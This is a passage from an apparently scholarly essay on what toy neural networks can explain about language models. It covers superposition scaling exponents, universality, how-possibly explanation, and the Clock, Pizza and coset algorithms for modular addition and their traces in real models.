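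Under weak superposition, the loss comes mostly from the features the network drops. Suppose feature i is active with probability proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, and the network keeps the first m features. The loss is then proportional to the combined probability of the others, which falls as 1/m^(α−1). With α = 1.5, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 29%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

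Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When there are many more directions than dimensions, the minimum average squared overlap, which Borobia and colleagues used in their measurements, is close to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 directions it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. The errors grow with the squared overlap, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss. This argument hardly depends on how frequent the features are, and the measured exponent stayed near 1 for three different patterns of frequency. It rose only when the frequencies were very uneven. For α above 1.5, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss, and the exponent is about 2(α − 1).

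Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as the features, because the last matrix in each model contains one direction for every token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. After allowing for a part of the loss that doesn't depend on model size, they found that the loss fell as a power of m, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results on DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

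The exponents are a little below 1 but close to what the toy model predicts. The overlaps are weaker evidence, since random directions also come close to the minimum. Only a matrix with bunched directions would fail this test. Tokens are only the features that researchers can list in advance, so the last matrix reveals little about how a model represents more abstract features in its middle layers.

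### Phases in small and large networks

In the original superposition research, Elhage and colleagues used "phase change" to mean any discontinuous change, rather than a change in the technical sense, in which the discontinuity arises only as a system becomes infinitely large. Their phase diagram therefore does not by itself connect superposition to universality classes, which physicists study mainly at phase transitions. The diagram also covers just two features in one dimension, so there is not a large amount of small-scale detail for averaging to remove.

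Guo and colleagues studied a transition closer to the physicists' sense of the term. They trained networks on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of 50 active at a time. Narrow networks represented some of these interchangeable features and dropped the rest. As the width increased, the represented share rose continuously until it reached 100% at a critical width. The loss fell slowly below that width and roughly in inverse proportion to the width above it. The transition is strictly sharp only in a limit where the width and the number of active features are both large and the total number of features is much larger still.

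The critical width comes from comparing the cost of dropping a feature with the cost of representing it. With n features, of which E are active on average, dropping one costs an error proportional to E/n. Representing it costs an error roughly proportional to

(E²/(mn)) log(n/E)

because of interference from the others. The two are of similar size when m is around E log(n/E), which is 265 for 50 active features out of 10,000, give or take a constant factor.

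To derive how much interference harms performance, Guo and colleagues treat it as bell-curve noise. Each output receives small contributions from many active features at once, and sums of many small contributions roughly follow a bell curve, as in the calculation with random numbers. The size of the noise depends on how many features are active, how strongly, and how much their directions overlap on average, but not on the exact arrangement of the directions. In a network with two dimensions and one or two active features, this averaging does not occur, so the arrangement matters and pentagons appear.

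A layer of a language model, with thousands of dimensions and probably many active features, looks more like the large network. This is another reason to doubt that the regular shapes carry over. However, the calculation is an approximation that ignores the fine structure of the directions and overestimates the noise that gets past the ReLU. Guo and colleagues also leave open whether their results extend to other architectures and losses.

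### The three questions for superposition

Toy experiments partly explain why certain conditions are necessary for superposition. It disappears if the model has enough dimensions, if features occur often, or if the researcher removes the ReLU. But the step after a language model's last matrix is a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and doesn't set negative numbers to zero as a ReLU does. Nobody has shown exactly what the step after a matrix must do to make superposition worthwhile.

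The argument from overlaps explains why the frequencies of features make little difference to the width exponent, but it can't show that attention heads are irrelevant, because the toy network has none. Morita's *Universality as Presupposed and Recovered Simplicity* distinguishes simplicity that is assumed from simplicity that is derived. The ideal gas law is simple because its derivation assumes simple molecules. Near a critical point, physicists begin with complicated systems and use renormalization to show which complications make no difference. The toy model's simplicity is mostly assumed. The comparison of four model families gives some empirical evidence that differences among transformers matter little to the width exponent, but it doesn't explain why.

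The third question is why such different systems share these features. Language has many rare words, and developers limit a model's width because computing power costs money. This roughly explains why language models would have many rare features and too few dimensions for them. If Povich is right, no better answer is needed. Researchers still have to establish that language models have rare features in their middle layers, just as physicists had to find out which liquids are symmetric.

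A full demonstration in Batterman and Rice's sense would involve a renormalization procedure for networks. Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, developed one for a restricted class. They begin with infinitely wide networks, whose outputs follow a bell-curve distribution that physicists can analyse exactly, and add weak corrections for finite width or a change in the loss. They write the function that the network learns as a sum of fixed patterns, or modes. With P training examples and a noise level κ, the network learns a share

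λₖ / (λₖ + κ/P)

of mode k, where λₖ measures how readily the network picks up that mode. For the data they consider, λₖ falls as a power of k, so the network learns the early modes well and the late ones hardly at all. Each renormalization step removes the latest modes and rescales the rest.

With enough data, these corrections become unimportant, and networks with different corrections behave like the same infinitely wide network. This shows why certain details are irrelevant, as Batterman and Rice require. But the result covers only wide, weakly non-linear networks. The toy model of superposition depends on a narrow hidden layer and a ReLU that makes a large difference, so it lies outside this class. Language models probably do too, if they rely on superposition.

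Peraza Coppola and colleagues also point out that "scale" has a clear meaning in a magnet or a fluid but no agreed meaning in a network. One could average over neighbouring words, similar features or successive layers, and each choice would define a different procedure. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want to build interpretability tools on renormalization but concede that there is no fundamental reason for networks to have the fixed points that define universality classes.

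Interpretability researchers also use "universality" for the claim that different networks learn the same features or circuits, which they have tested on small networks trained on group operations, among others. This is separate from the claim that networks share an exponent. According to the argument from overlaps, a network's loss falls as 1/m whichever features it represents, so two language models could share an exponent and have no features in common. Two networks could also learn the same frequent features but have different exponents if one also represents the rare features and the other drops them.

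### Details that do make a difference

Redwood Research found that the phase diagrams look quite different with other activation functions. The ReLU is therefore a relevant detail, and we should not expect the diagrams' boundaries to hold in a language model that uses a smoother function.

Universality may still hold in other respects. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at 31 °C and water at 374 °C, but near those temperatures both fluids follow the same power laws. Physicists expect systems in the same class to share exponents, but not the positions of their phase boundaries. Similarly, the threshold for two features in one dimension varies with the set-up, while the loss from superposition always shrinks with p².

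Other results show that more than the boundaries can change. *alternative models of superposition* describes a toy network whose loss counted only errors on active features. The network packed dozens of features into two dimensions, where the original network stored five. This makes sense because interference with inactive features no longer increased the loss. The work took only about 30 hours, and its writers are not confident in it. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* reports that different starting weights can also change how superposition develops.

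In a further example from Liu and colleagues' own experiments, changing the weight decay moved a network from strong to weak superposition on the same data, and its exponent changed accordingly. They needed reversed weight decay to make the toy network represent everything, but language models show signs of strong superposition without it. They suspect that the softmax or the loss is responsible. The toy model may therefore correctly describe the consequences of strong superposition in language models without explaining what causes it.

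Training speed is the clearest case where the toy and its target differ. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a fixed teacher with 1,024 features. Without superposition, the loss fell with training time t as 1/t^((a+2b−1)/a), where a describes how quickly the features become rarer and b how quickly they become less important. With a = 1.1 and b = 0, that exponent is only about 0.09. When the student had too few dimensions and had to use superposition, the exponent in the middle of training was about 1 whatever the values of a and b. This difference can't be attributed to superposition alone, because the students without it also lacked a ReLU and a bias, and the exponent near 1 appears only when both are present.

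Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, find that the loss of language models falls with training time as about 1/t^(1/3), where t also accounts for the learning rate. They attribute this exponent to the softmax, and cite Chen and colleagues as preliminary evidence that networks form more than one universality class. The toy networks and the language models thus have similar exponents for width but different exponents for training time. Since a detail such as the softmax can determine one behaviour and be irrelevant to another, anyone who claims that a toy model and a language model belong to the same class has to specify the behaviour.

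### One exponent, several mechanisms

Liu and Gore hypothesize that today's language models form a class with fixed exponents. For a model of width m and depth ℓ (its number of layers), they write the loss as

L = c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ + L₀

Details of the data and architecture change the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃ but not the exponents. They attribute the width term to superposition and the depth term to many layers doing similar work, so that their errors partly average out. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more testing and that many researchers instead trace the exponents to power laws in the data.

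If the hypothesis is right, an exponent is poor evidence for a mechanism, because developers usually make models wider and deeper together. If width is always 64 times depth, then c₃/ℓ equals 64c₃/m, and the width and depth terms add up to (c₂ + 64c₃)/m. The loss then falls as 1/m regardless of how much of it comes from superposition and how much from depth. Liu and Gore acknowledge that they can't separate the coefficients for the Farseer models, whose width is exactly proportional to depth. They calculate that depth accounts for one third of the size-dependent loss in a model of the best shape. The exponent of 0.91 that Liu and colleagues measured for width therefore probably reflects depth as well.

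The toy models produce an exponent of 1 in more than one way. Under weak superposition, the loss also falls as 1/m when feature frequencies fall as 1/i², although the network drops the rare features. Liu and colleagues have some evidence against this alternative. Token frequencies fall roughly as 1/i, and weak superposition predicts a much slower improvement for that distribution. But this evidence depends on tokens being the right features to count. In Chen and colleagues' formula for training without superposition, a = 2 and b = 0.5 give an exponent of exactly 1. A network without superposition learns its features one after another, while the networks with superposition learn them in parallel.

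Other theories derive 1/m without referring to features. If m parts of a network independently perform the same task with some noise, averaging their outputs makes the squared error proportional to 1/m. Liu and colleagues respond that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more parameters than they need, whereas language models have too few dimensions for everything they represent.

Even when the loss falls with width at the same exponent in two sets of superposition networks, it can follow different laws as the average number of active features changes. Liu and colleagues found that the loss was roughly proportional to that number, while Guo and colleagues found that, above the critical width, it grew approximately with the number's square. The settings differ, since Liu and colleagues' networks had fewer than eight features active on average and Guo and colleagues' theory assumes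 many.

To test whether superposition explains the effect of width on loss in language models, researchers could train models of different widths with the same number of layers, which would separate the width term from the depth term. They could also change the overlaps at a fixed width and check whether the loss changes by the predicted amount. A recent architecture, nGPT, keeps the rows of its weight matrices at length 1 and trains faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that it trains faster because it promotes superposition, but nGPT also constrains the model's hidden activations, which could be the cause instead. Liu and colleagues also expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mostly added layers. Even a well-confirmed law for width might therefore describe only a small part of the improvement in the largest models.

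## How a network could compute and how it does

Two language models can improve with size at the same rate and still work quite differently inside. To find out how a model does a particular task, researchers need an explanation specific to that task. Philosophers distinguish two kinds of explanation. A how-possibly explanation describes what could produce a phenomenon, whether or not it actually does. A how-actually explanation describes what does produce it, and must be at least approximately true.

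Schelling's model gives a how-possibly explanation of segregation. It shows that neighbourhoods could separate by colour even if everyone would be content in a mixed area. To explain how Chicago actually became segregated, someone would have to show that such mild preferences, rather than incomes or housing policy, determined where people in the city moved.

A mechanism that researchers find in a toy network may be a how-actually explanation of that network, because they can check it against the weights, but only a how-possibly explanation of a language model that does a similar task.

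### What a how-possibly claim asserts

Verreault-Julien writes a how-actually explanation as "p because q" and a how-possibly explanation as "possibly (p because q)". In Schelling's case, p is the segregation and q is the mild preference. "Possibly" applies to the whole explanation, including the link between p and q. Even in a segregated city whose residents have mild preferences, those preferences may not have caused the segregation.

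Verreault-Julien adds in *Understanding With Models* that a model is evidence for such a claim, not the explanation itself. This answers the objection that many models describe impossible things, such as infinite populations. A model's assumptions can be impossible as long as the claim about the world is possible. A model can also support the opposite claim, that p could not happen because of q.

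The value of a how-possibly claim depends on what "possibly" means. On one reading, an explanation is possible if nothing we know rules it out. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling*, points out that on this reading, the less we know, the more explanations are possible. In early 2021, specialists trying to explain rare blood clots after a COVID-19 vaccination could not rule out the vaccine's viral vector, an additive or the production process. A layperson could have ruled out even less, but the longer list would not have been more valuable. The same problem arises with frontier language models, because we know so little about how they do most tasks that almost any mechanism is possible in this weak sense.

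On another view, a toy model shows that something is possible if the world it describes is credible, like the world of a realistic novel. Sjölin Wirling objects in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?* that a coherent story can describe something impossible, such as police officers who foresee crimes. Defenders of toy models therefore have to say which kind of possibility they mean and what background knowledge keeps their judgements reliable.

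Trained networks establish possibility more directly than Schelling's grid does, because they are real neural networks and nobody has to judge whether they are credible. But a hand-built network shows only that suitable weights exist, and even a trained one doesn't show that training on ordinary text could find them.

Grüne-Yanoff's *Appraising Non-Representational Models* explains how people can learn about the world from models that show only what is possible. People learn from a model when it justifies a change in their confidence in a hypothesis about the world. Many people believed that segregation required racist preferences, and Schelling's model gave them a reason to doubt it. A policymaker who accepted that reason might choose different policies. Toy networks can likewise give people reason to doubt claims about what networks can't do. The superposition model did this for the claim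 that a network can't represent more features than it has dimensions. People who never believed the claim learn less from such a result.

### Models with and without a theory behind them

Reutlinger and colleagues argue that whether a toy model can give how-actually understanding depends partly on its relation to established theory. An embedded toy model is a model of a well-confirmed framework theory. For example, a model of the Sun and one planet is embedded in Newtonian mechanics. An astronomer can use Newton's laws to add the other planets and estimate how much they will change the orbit, and so has good reason to regard the simple model as approximately true.

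An autonomous toy model has no such theory behind it. Examples include Schelling's model and a model of incomes that the physicists Drăgulescu and Yakovenko published in 2000. In the income model, randomly chosen pairs of agents repeatedly pool their money and divide it at random. The resulting distribution shares important features with real income distributions. But the model's mathematics comes from the physics of colliding gas molecules, which is not a confirmed theory of economic exchange.

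A model gives a how-actually explanation only if it can be interpreted so that its idealizations don't make it false in the respects that matter. Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways to do this. The modeller could correct the idealizations, but an autonomous model has no theory to guide the corrections. Or the modeller could follow Strevens and say that the omitted factors make no difference. That is doubtful for Schelling's model, since income may well affect where people live. Finally, the modeller could say that the model describes a tendency, but without a theory nobody knows how that tendency combines with other causes.

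They conclude only that some autonomous models fail to give how-actually understanding. One reply is that Schelling's result survives many changes to the assumptions, which suggests that the details don't matter. But Verreault-Julien notes that the result depends on whether agents' preferences have a sharp threshold or change gradually.

Reutlinger and colleagues say how-possibly understanding has three uses. Its modal use is to settle questions about what is possible or necessary, as Schelling's model did. Its heuristic use is to help people build better models. For example, other physicists modified the income model so that agents save part of their money, and it then fitted the data more closely. Its pedagogical use is to help students grasp an idea quickly.

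Adding realism can also make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström used demographic data to build a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents. It is much more realistic than Schelling's model, but Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp it as a whole.

### Whether deep learning has a framework theory

If deep learning had a theory comparable to Newton's, researchers could calculate which results from a toy network should also hold in a language model. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. They point to exactly solvable settings, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, better theories of hyperparameters, and behaviours that recur across many systems.

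Their title is in the future tense, and they call current understanding primitive. Engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. So toy networks are not yet embedded models in the required sense, although some models of training dynamics may come close within a limited range.

A framework theory has to justify the idealizations, and the equation that updates a network's weights doesn't do this on its own, though it holds for both toy networks and language models and could be called an exact law. A network's designers also know its architecture, data and task, and Simon and colleagues say that the obstacle is complexity, since nothing about the learning process is hidden. But we can't tell from the update equation alone whether replacing English text with sums changes the mechanism the network learns.

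The MIT bag model in particle physics, which Reutlinger and colleagues describe as a borderline case, may be a better comparison. Physicists have a well-confirmed theory of quarks, but it is extremely hard to solve at low energies. The bag model treats a particle as a hard sphere in which quarks move freely. The theory inspired this model, and physicists justify it by explaining informally how the two are related, but it is not a model of the theory. Reutlinger and colleagues leave open what kind of understanding such models provide.

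Even a mature learning mechanics might not support toy circuits. Simon and colleagues want it to describe coarse statistics of training, and they compare it to physics and interpretability to biology. They also expect it to fail in many small or handcrafted cases. Such a theory could confirm a scaling exponent and still leave open which algorithm a network uses to add two numbers, and it might not even apply to the toy network in which someone found the algorithm.

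### Addition as rotation

Modular addition is the best-known case in which researchers have worked out a trained network's algorithm. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

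The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour takes up 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2, the right answer.

The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and its sine, so it can't simply add the angles. It needs these identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

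sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The coordinates of 9 are (0, −1), and those of 5 are about (−0.87, 0.5). The identities give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the new cosine and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87 for the new sine. These are the coordinates of 60°.

The network then scores every possible answer. For an answer at angle γ, the score is

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

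Since γ is fixed for each answer, the network's last matrix can store cos γ and sin γ as weights. The right answer gets the highest possible score, 1, but its neighbours on the 12-hour clock get 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours would score only about 0.0015 less than the right answer.

The network solves this by using several circles at once, on which the numbers advance at different speeds, or frequencies. On a second clock, each hour might take up 150° instead of 30°. Neighbouring numbers are then far apart, and adding the scores from both clocks makes the answer much clearer:

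| Candidate answer to 9 + 5 | First clock (30° per hour) | Second clock (150° per hour) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The remaining answers mirror these, so 1 scores the same as 3. The gap between the right answer's score and the next highest has grown from 0.13 to 1. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies. Each step from one number to the next covers 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a full turn, depending on the frequency.

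### How well the evidence supports the algorithm

The first sign of this algorithm was periodic structure throughout the network. Nanda and colleagues found that the vectors for the 113 numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at six frequencies, and that the later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that turns neurons into scores was within 0.55% of one built only from the cosines and sines of those five frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form above accounted for 95% of the variance in the final scores.

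They also tested the algorithm by intervening. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts of the scores outside the algorithm were slightly harmful. A formula with a single frequency closely matched 433 of the 512 neurons, and replacing those neurons with the formula raised the loss by only 3%.

For this network, the result comes close to a how-actually explanation, but 79 neurons did not fit the formula well. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, add that the original analysis did not explain how ReLU neurons produce the products in the identities.

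The analysis also explained grokking in this network, which fitted its training examples early but only began to get new sums right after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage using only the five frequencies, and how much worse it did on the training examples without them. The rotation algorithm formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while performance on new sums hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorized answers, and performance on new sums jumped.

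This refutes the claim that a sudden gain in ability requires an equally sudden change inside the network, which is the kind of lesson Grüne-Yanoff describes. It doesn't show that the sudden gains reported in language models have gradual causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated such measures most completely. Researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues could not use theirs to predict when the jump would come.

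### The pizza algorithm

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found that very similar networks can add in another way. They trained small transformers on addition that wraps around at 59. They call the rotation algorithm the Clock. Some of their networks used what they call the Pizza, which also puts numbers on circles but takes the midpoint between two numbers instead of adding their angles.

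On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between 270° and 150°. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 lies in the opposite direction, at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle. The network only has to find the line nearest to a midpoint, and the areas around the lines look like slices of pizza.

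This method has a weakness that the Clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although 1 + 7 = 8 and 2 + 8 = 10. The score formula reflects this, because it multiplies the Clock's score by

|cos((α − β)/2)|

which is 1 when the two numbers are equal and 0 when they are opposite. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left one Pizza network with a single circle, it got 33% of the sums right. With three circles, it got 91% right.

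The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores from an isolated circle in that network, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula. This is good evidence that the network was not using an inaccurate version of the Clock algorithm. A researcher who looked only at the circles in the number vectors would have missed the difference, because both algorithms begin with the same circles.

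Which algorithm a network learns depends largely on attention. The Clock needs to multiply one input by another. Attention can do this because it multiplies the information it moves by weights that depend on the inputs. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU neurons can compute. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero, where the attention weights are constant, to its normal level. As attention grew stronger, the networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, with wider networks switching at higher strengths. Some networks may combine the two algorithms.

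Many networks didn't clearly fit either description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, passed a strict test for circular representations. A network that fails the test may still use one of the two algorithms, but the low pass rates make tidy circles look less typical. The Clock is thus a how-actually explanation of some networks and only a how-possibly explanation of others with the same task, training data and perfect accuracy.

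### A dispute over shuffles

Modular addition is a group operation. Another is combining two shuffles of a short list into the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks learn all such operations in the same general way, by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices to combine elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, so the method reduces to the Clock.

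Stander, Yu, Fan and Biderman reached a different conclusion in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2024), which studied networks trained on shuffles. They found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the first item to the third place. If one shuffle moves item 1 to place 3, and the next moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, their combination moves item 1 to place 5. A network can identify the combined shuffle by finding enough facts like this, without multiplying matrices.

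McCracken and colleagues take this result to refute the general claim of the earlier proposal, since the networks were trained under identical conditions. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi, Drori and Gross argued that both accounts were incomplete and tried to turn explanations into mathematical guarantees of accuracy. With their own account, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier accounts alone yielded no useful guarantee.

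All these teams had full access to small networks and knew the mathematics of the task. They still disagreed about the mechanism, because evidence that a network's activations match a mathematical description can be consistent with more than one way of computing the answer. Proving a network's accuracy is a stricter test, similar to Hilton's proposal that people who understand a network should be able to calculate its performance. But most networks in that experiment did not reach the 95% guarantee.

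### One algorithm at a higher level

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a number can be identified from its remainders. In the earlier example of 9 + 5 on the 12-hour clock, the answer leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is therefore 2, the only number on both lists.

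The theorem can't split up prime numbers such as 59 and 113, because they have no smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues therefore define approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers close together on one of the network's circles. Each neuron is active for the numbers in one such set. One set leaves many possible answers, but the sets from several circles overlap most strongly at the right answer.

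They prove that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of n, the number at which addition wraps around. If a network uses m randomly chosen frequencies, then the right answer beats every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, whenever

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of the maximum score. This is close to the five that Nanda and colleagues found, although the formula gives a sufficient number, not a minimum.

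The experiments covered transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, and both prime and composite values of n. The researchers could replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without reducing accuracy, but later layers in transformers needed more complicated formulas. When n was 66, the networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets, as expected from the abstract algorithm. The researchers did not test the many groups between modular addition and shuffles, and they left the extension to all groups as a conjecture.

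The unification is more general but less precise than the accounts it combines. It explains why different networks need few frequencies, but not why the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers and the Clock does not. Someone who wants to predict the effects of damaging a network would still need to know which of the two algorithms the network uses.

The work also shows that theory is far from guiding such predictions. Mathematicians had proved that, in an idealized network with one hidden layer, the solution that gives the right answer the largest lead uses all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Networks with fixed input codes do learn that many, but networks with trainable input vectors or more layers learn only a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this change but don't know why it happens.

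### Addition in language models

A language model has a harder task than these toy networks, because ordinary sums don't wrap around and the model has to learn them from text along with everything else. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu, Sharan and Jia found that a version of GPT-2 also represents numbers with waves of different frequencies. It uses slow waves to estimate the size of the answer and fast ones to determine details such as whether it is even. When they trained the same kind of model from scratch on addition, it learned only the slow waves and was less accurate. Training a network on sums alone can therefore mislead us about how a language model adds.

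In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three language models with six to eight billion parameters and found that they represent the numbers from 0 to 99 on a helix. One component of the helix grows steadily with the number, while the others go around circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, 36 and 46 are at the same point on the circle that repeats every 10. In their account, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last position in the prompt, and later layers produce the helix of the sum and read the answer from it.

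They call this a version of the Clock, and they tested it by intervening on the language models. But they acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the neurons turn two helices into a third. The Clock and the Pizza differ at this step, so the evidence for circles is stronger than the evidence for the Clock in particular.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch, Mueller and Belinkov gave a less orderly account of some of the same language models. They found individual neurons that apply simple rules of thumb. One might be active when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. No single rule gives the answer, but each raises the scores of some candidates, and the correct one usually ends up with the highest total. They concluded that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" instead of one algorithm.

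The two accounts may be compatible. A ReLU neuron that responds to a wave will be active for a range of numbers or for numbers with similar remainders, which can look like a rule of thumb. But the Clock would apply in the same way to all sums, while a collection of rules could work well for some and badly for others. To decide between the accounts, researchers would need to explain the models' mistakes as well as their correct answers.

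*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) traces a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Anthropic researchers used a substitute network with more interpretable parts to propose a circuit, then tested it with interventions on the original model. One path estimated the answer as roughly 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, apparently by recalling a memorized table. Together, the paths gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. That method is a good how-possibly explanation, but it isn't what the researchers found in the circuit.

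The use of circles to represent numbers is the feature of the toy networks that carried over best to language models. This was not a trivial prediction, since a language model could have stored numbers only by size or treated them as unrelated words. The toy work gave researchers a specific structure to look for, which is the heuristic use that Reutlinger and colleagues describe.

The language models use different frequencies from the toy network. Theirs match our decimal notation, while the toy network's frequencies of 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 have no special significance for sums that wrap around at 113. The toy task also did not require estimating the size of an answer. Nobody has explained addition in a language model nearly as completely as Nanda and colleagues explained it in their small network. The language models studied are also far weaker than today's frontier models, which might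 add differently.

McCracken and colleagues' abstract algorithm seems to fit Claude's sum rather well, since "about 92" and "ends in 5" each pick out a set of numbers, and the two sets share one likely answer. But the algorithm would also fit the collection of rules that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and perhaps most methods that combine partial information, so fitting it is a weak test of whether a mechanism has transferred.

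The difference between the Clock and the Pizza suggests a sharper test. The sums 36 + 41 and 38 + 39 both equal 77. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 and 41 are opposite each other, while 38 and 39 are neighbours. If a language model used the Pizza on that circle, the circle would contribute nothing to the score for 77 when the model added 36 and 41, but 95% of its full strength when it added 38 and 39. If the model used the Clock, the two contributions would be equal. Researchers could isolate the circle, as Zhong and colleagues did in their small networks, and measure its contribution to each sum.

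## Toy models that produce concepts and methods

The circles in small addition networks gave researchers a specific structure to look for in language models. Toy models can also yield a quantity to measure or a method to try, rather than a hypothesis about a mechanism. Philosophers call this exploratory modelling.

### What exploratory models are for

Gelfert (2018), in *Models in Search of Targets*, argues that exploration is a core function of models, alongside explanation, prediction and representation. Scientists explore when they have no workable theory of their subject, and sometimes before they know whether their observations belong to a single phenomenon. Gelfert describes four exploratory uses of models, which can overlap.

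One use of a toy model is as a starting point for inquiry. In 1953 the engineer Louis Pipes modelled traffic by assuming that each driver stays farther behind the car in front at higher speeds. The model was incomplete, but researchers developed many better ones from it.

A model can also be a proof of principle, often for a method. The Lotka–Volterra equations treat the numbers of predators and prey as continuous quantities. Animals come in whole numbers, but the equations still reproduce the cycles that ecologists see in lynx and hares, so continuous mathematics is good enough for this purpose. The equations also offer a potential explanation, Gelfert's third use, by showing how the cycles could arise without famine or disease.

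The last use of toy models is to test whether their target is well chosen. In 1952 Alan Turing described two chemicals that could turn a uniform tissue into a patterned one. One spreads slowly and stimulates production of both itself and the other, which spreads quickly and inhibits the first. Together they produce regularly spaced peaks. Turing wanted to explain how embryos acquire their shape, but the fruit fly's embryo turned out to develop in a much more complicated way, and for decades most developmental biologists considered the model irrelevant. Then in 1995 Shigeru Kondo and Rihito Asai destroyed some of the pigment cells in an angelfish's stripe. The stripe below bent upwards and partly filled the gap, as it did in simulations of Turing's model. In zebrafish, biologists later traced the stripes to interactions between neighbouring cells instead of two spreading chemicals. They kept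 Turing's idea of local activation with long-range inhibition but applied it to different targets.

In *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models*, Massimi (2019) distinguishes models whose target is known not to exist from models whose target is hypothetical. Maxwell's model of the ether is now an example of the first kind, and the models of supersymmetric particles that physicists use at the Large Hadron Collider are examples of the second. Massimi argues that both kinds can teach people what is possible. The superposition model has a target of each kind. Researchers can test the hypothesis that a given layer of a language model uses superposition, but the larger network that the layer supposedly simulates doesn't exist.

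Exploratory use overlaps with how-possibly explanation, since Gelfert's list includes potential explanations, but a concept or a method doesn't have to explain anything. For example, someone can learn that a feature takes up half a dimension without learning why. Concepts also differ from explanations in that it makes more sense to ask whether they are useful than whether they are true.

### A measure, a vocabulary and a method

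The most precise concept Elhage and colleagues introduced is fractional dimensionality, D, which measures how much of a dimension is dedicated to a single feature. In the toy network, D revealed that features were arranged in unexpected pentagons and tetrahedra. Researchers can calculate D for any list of directions, including one from a language model, but the result depends heavily on which directions are in the list.

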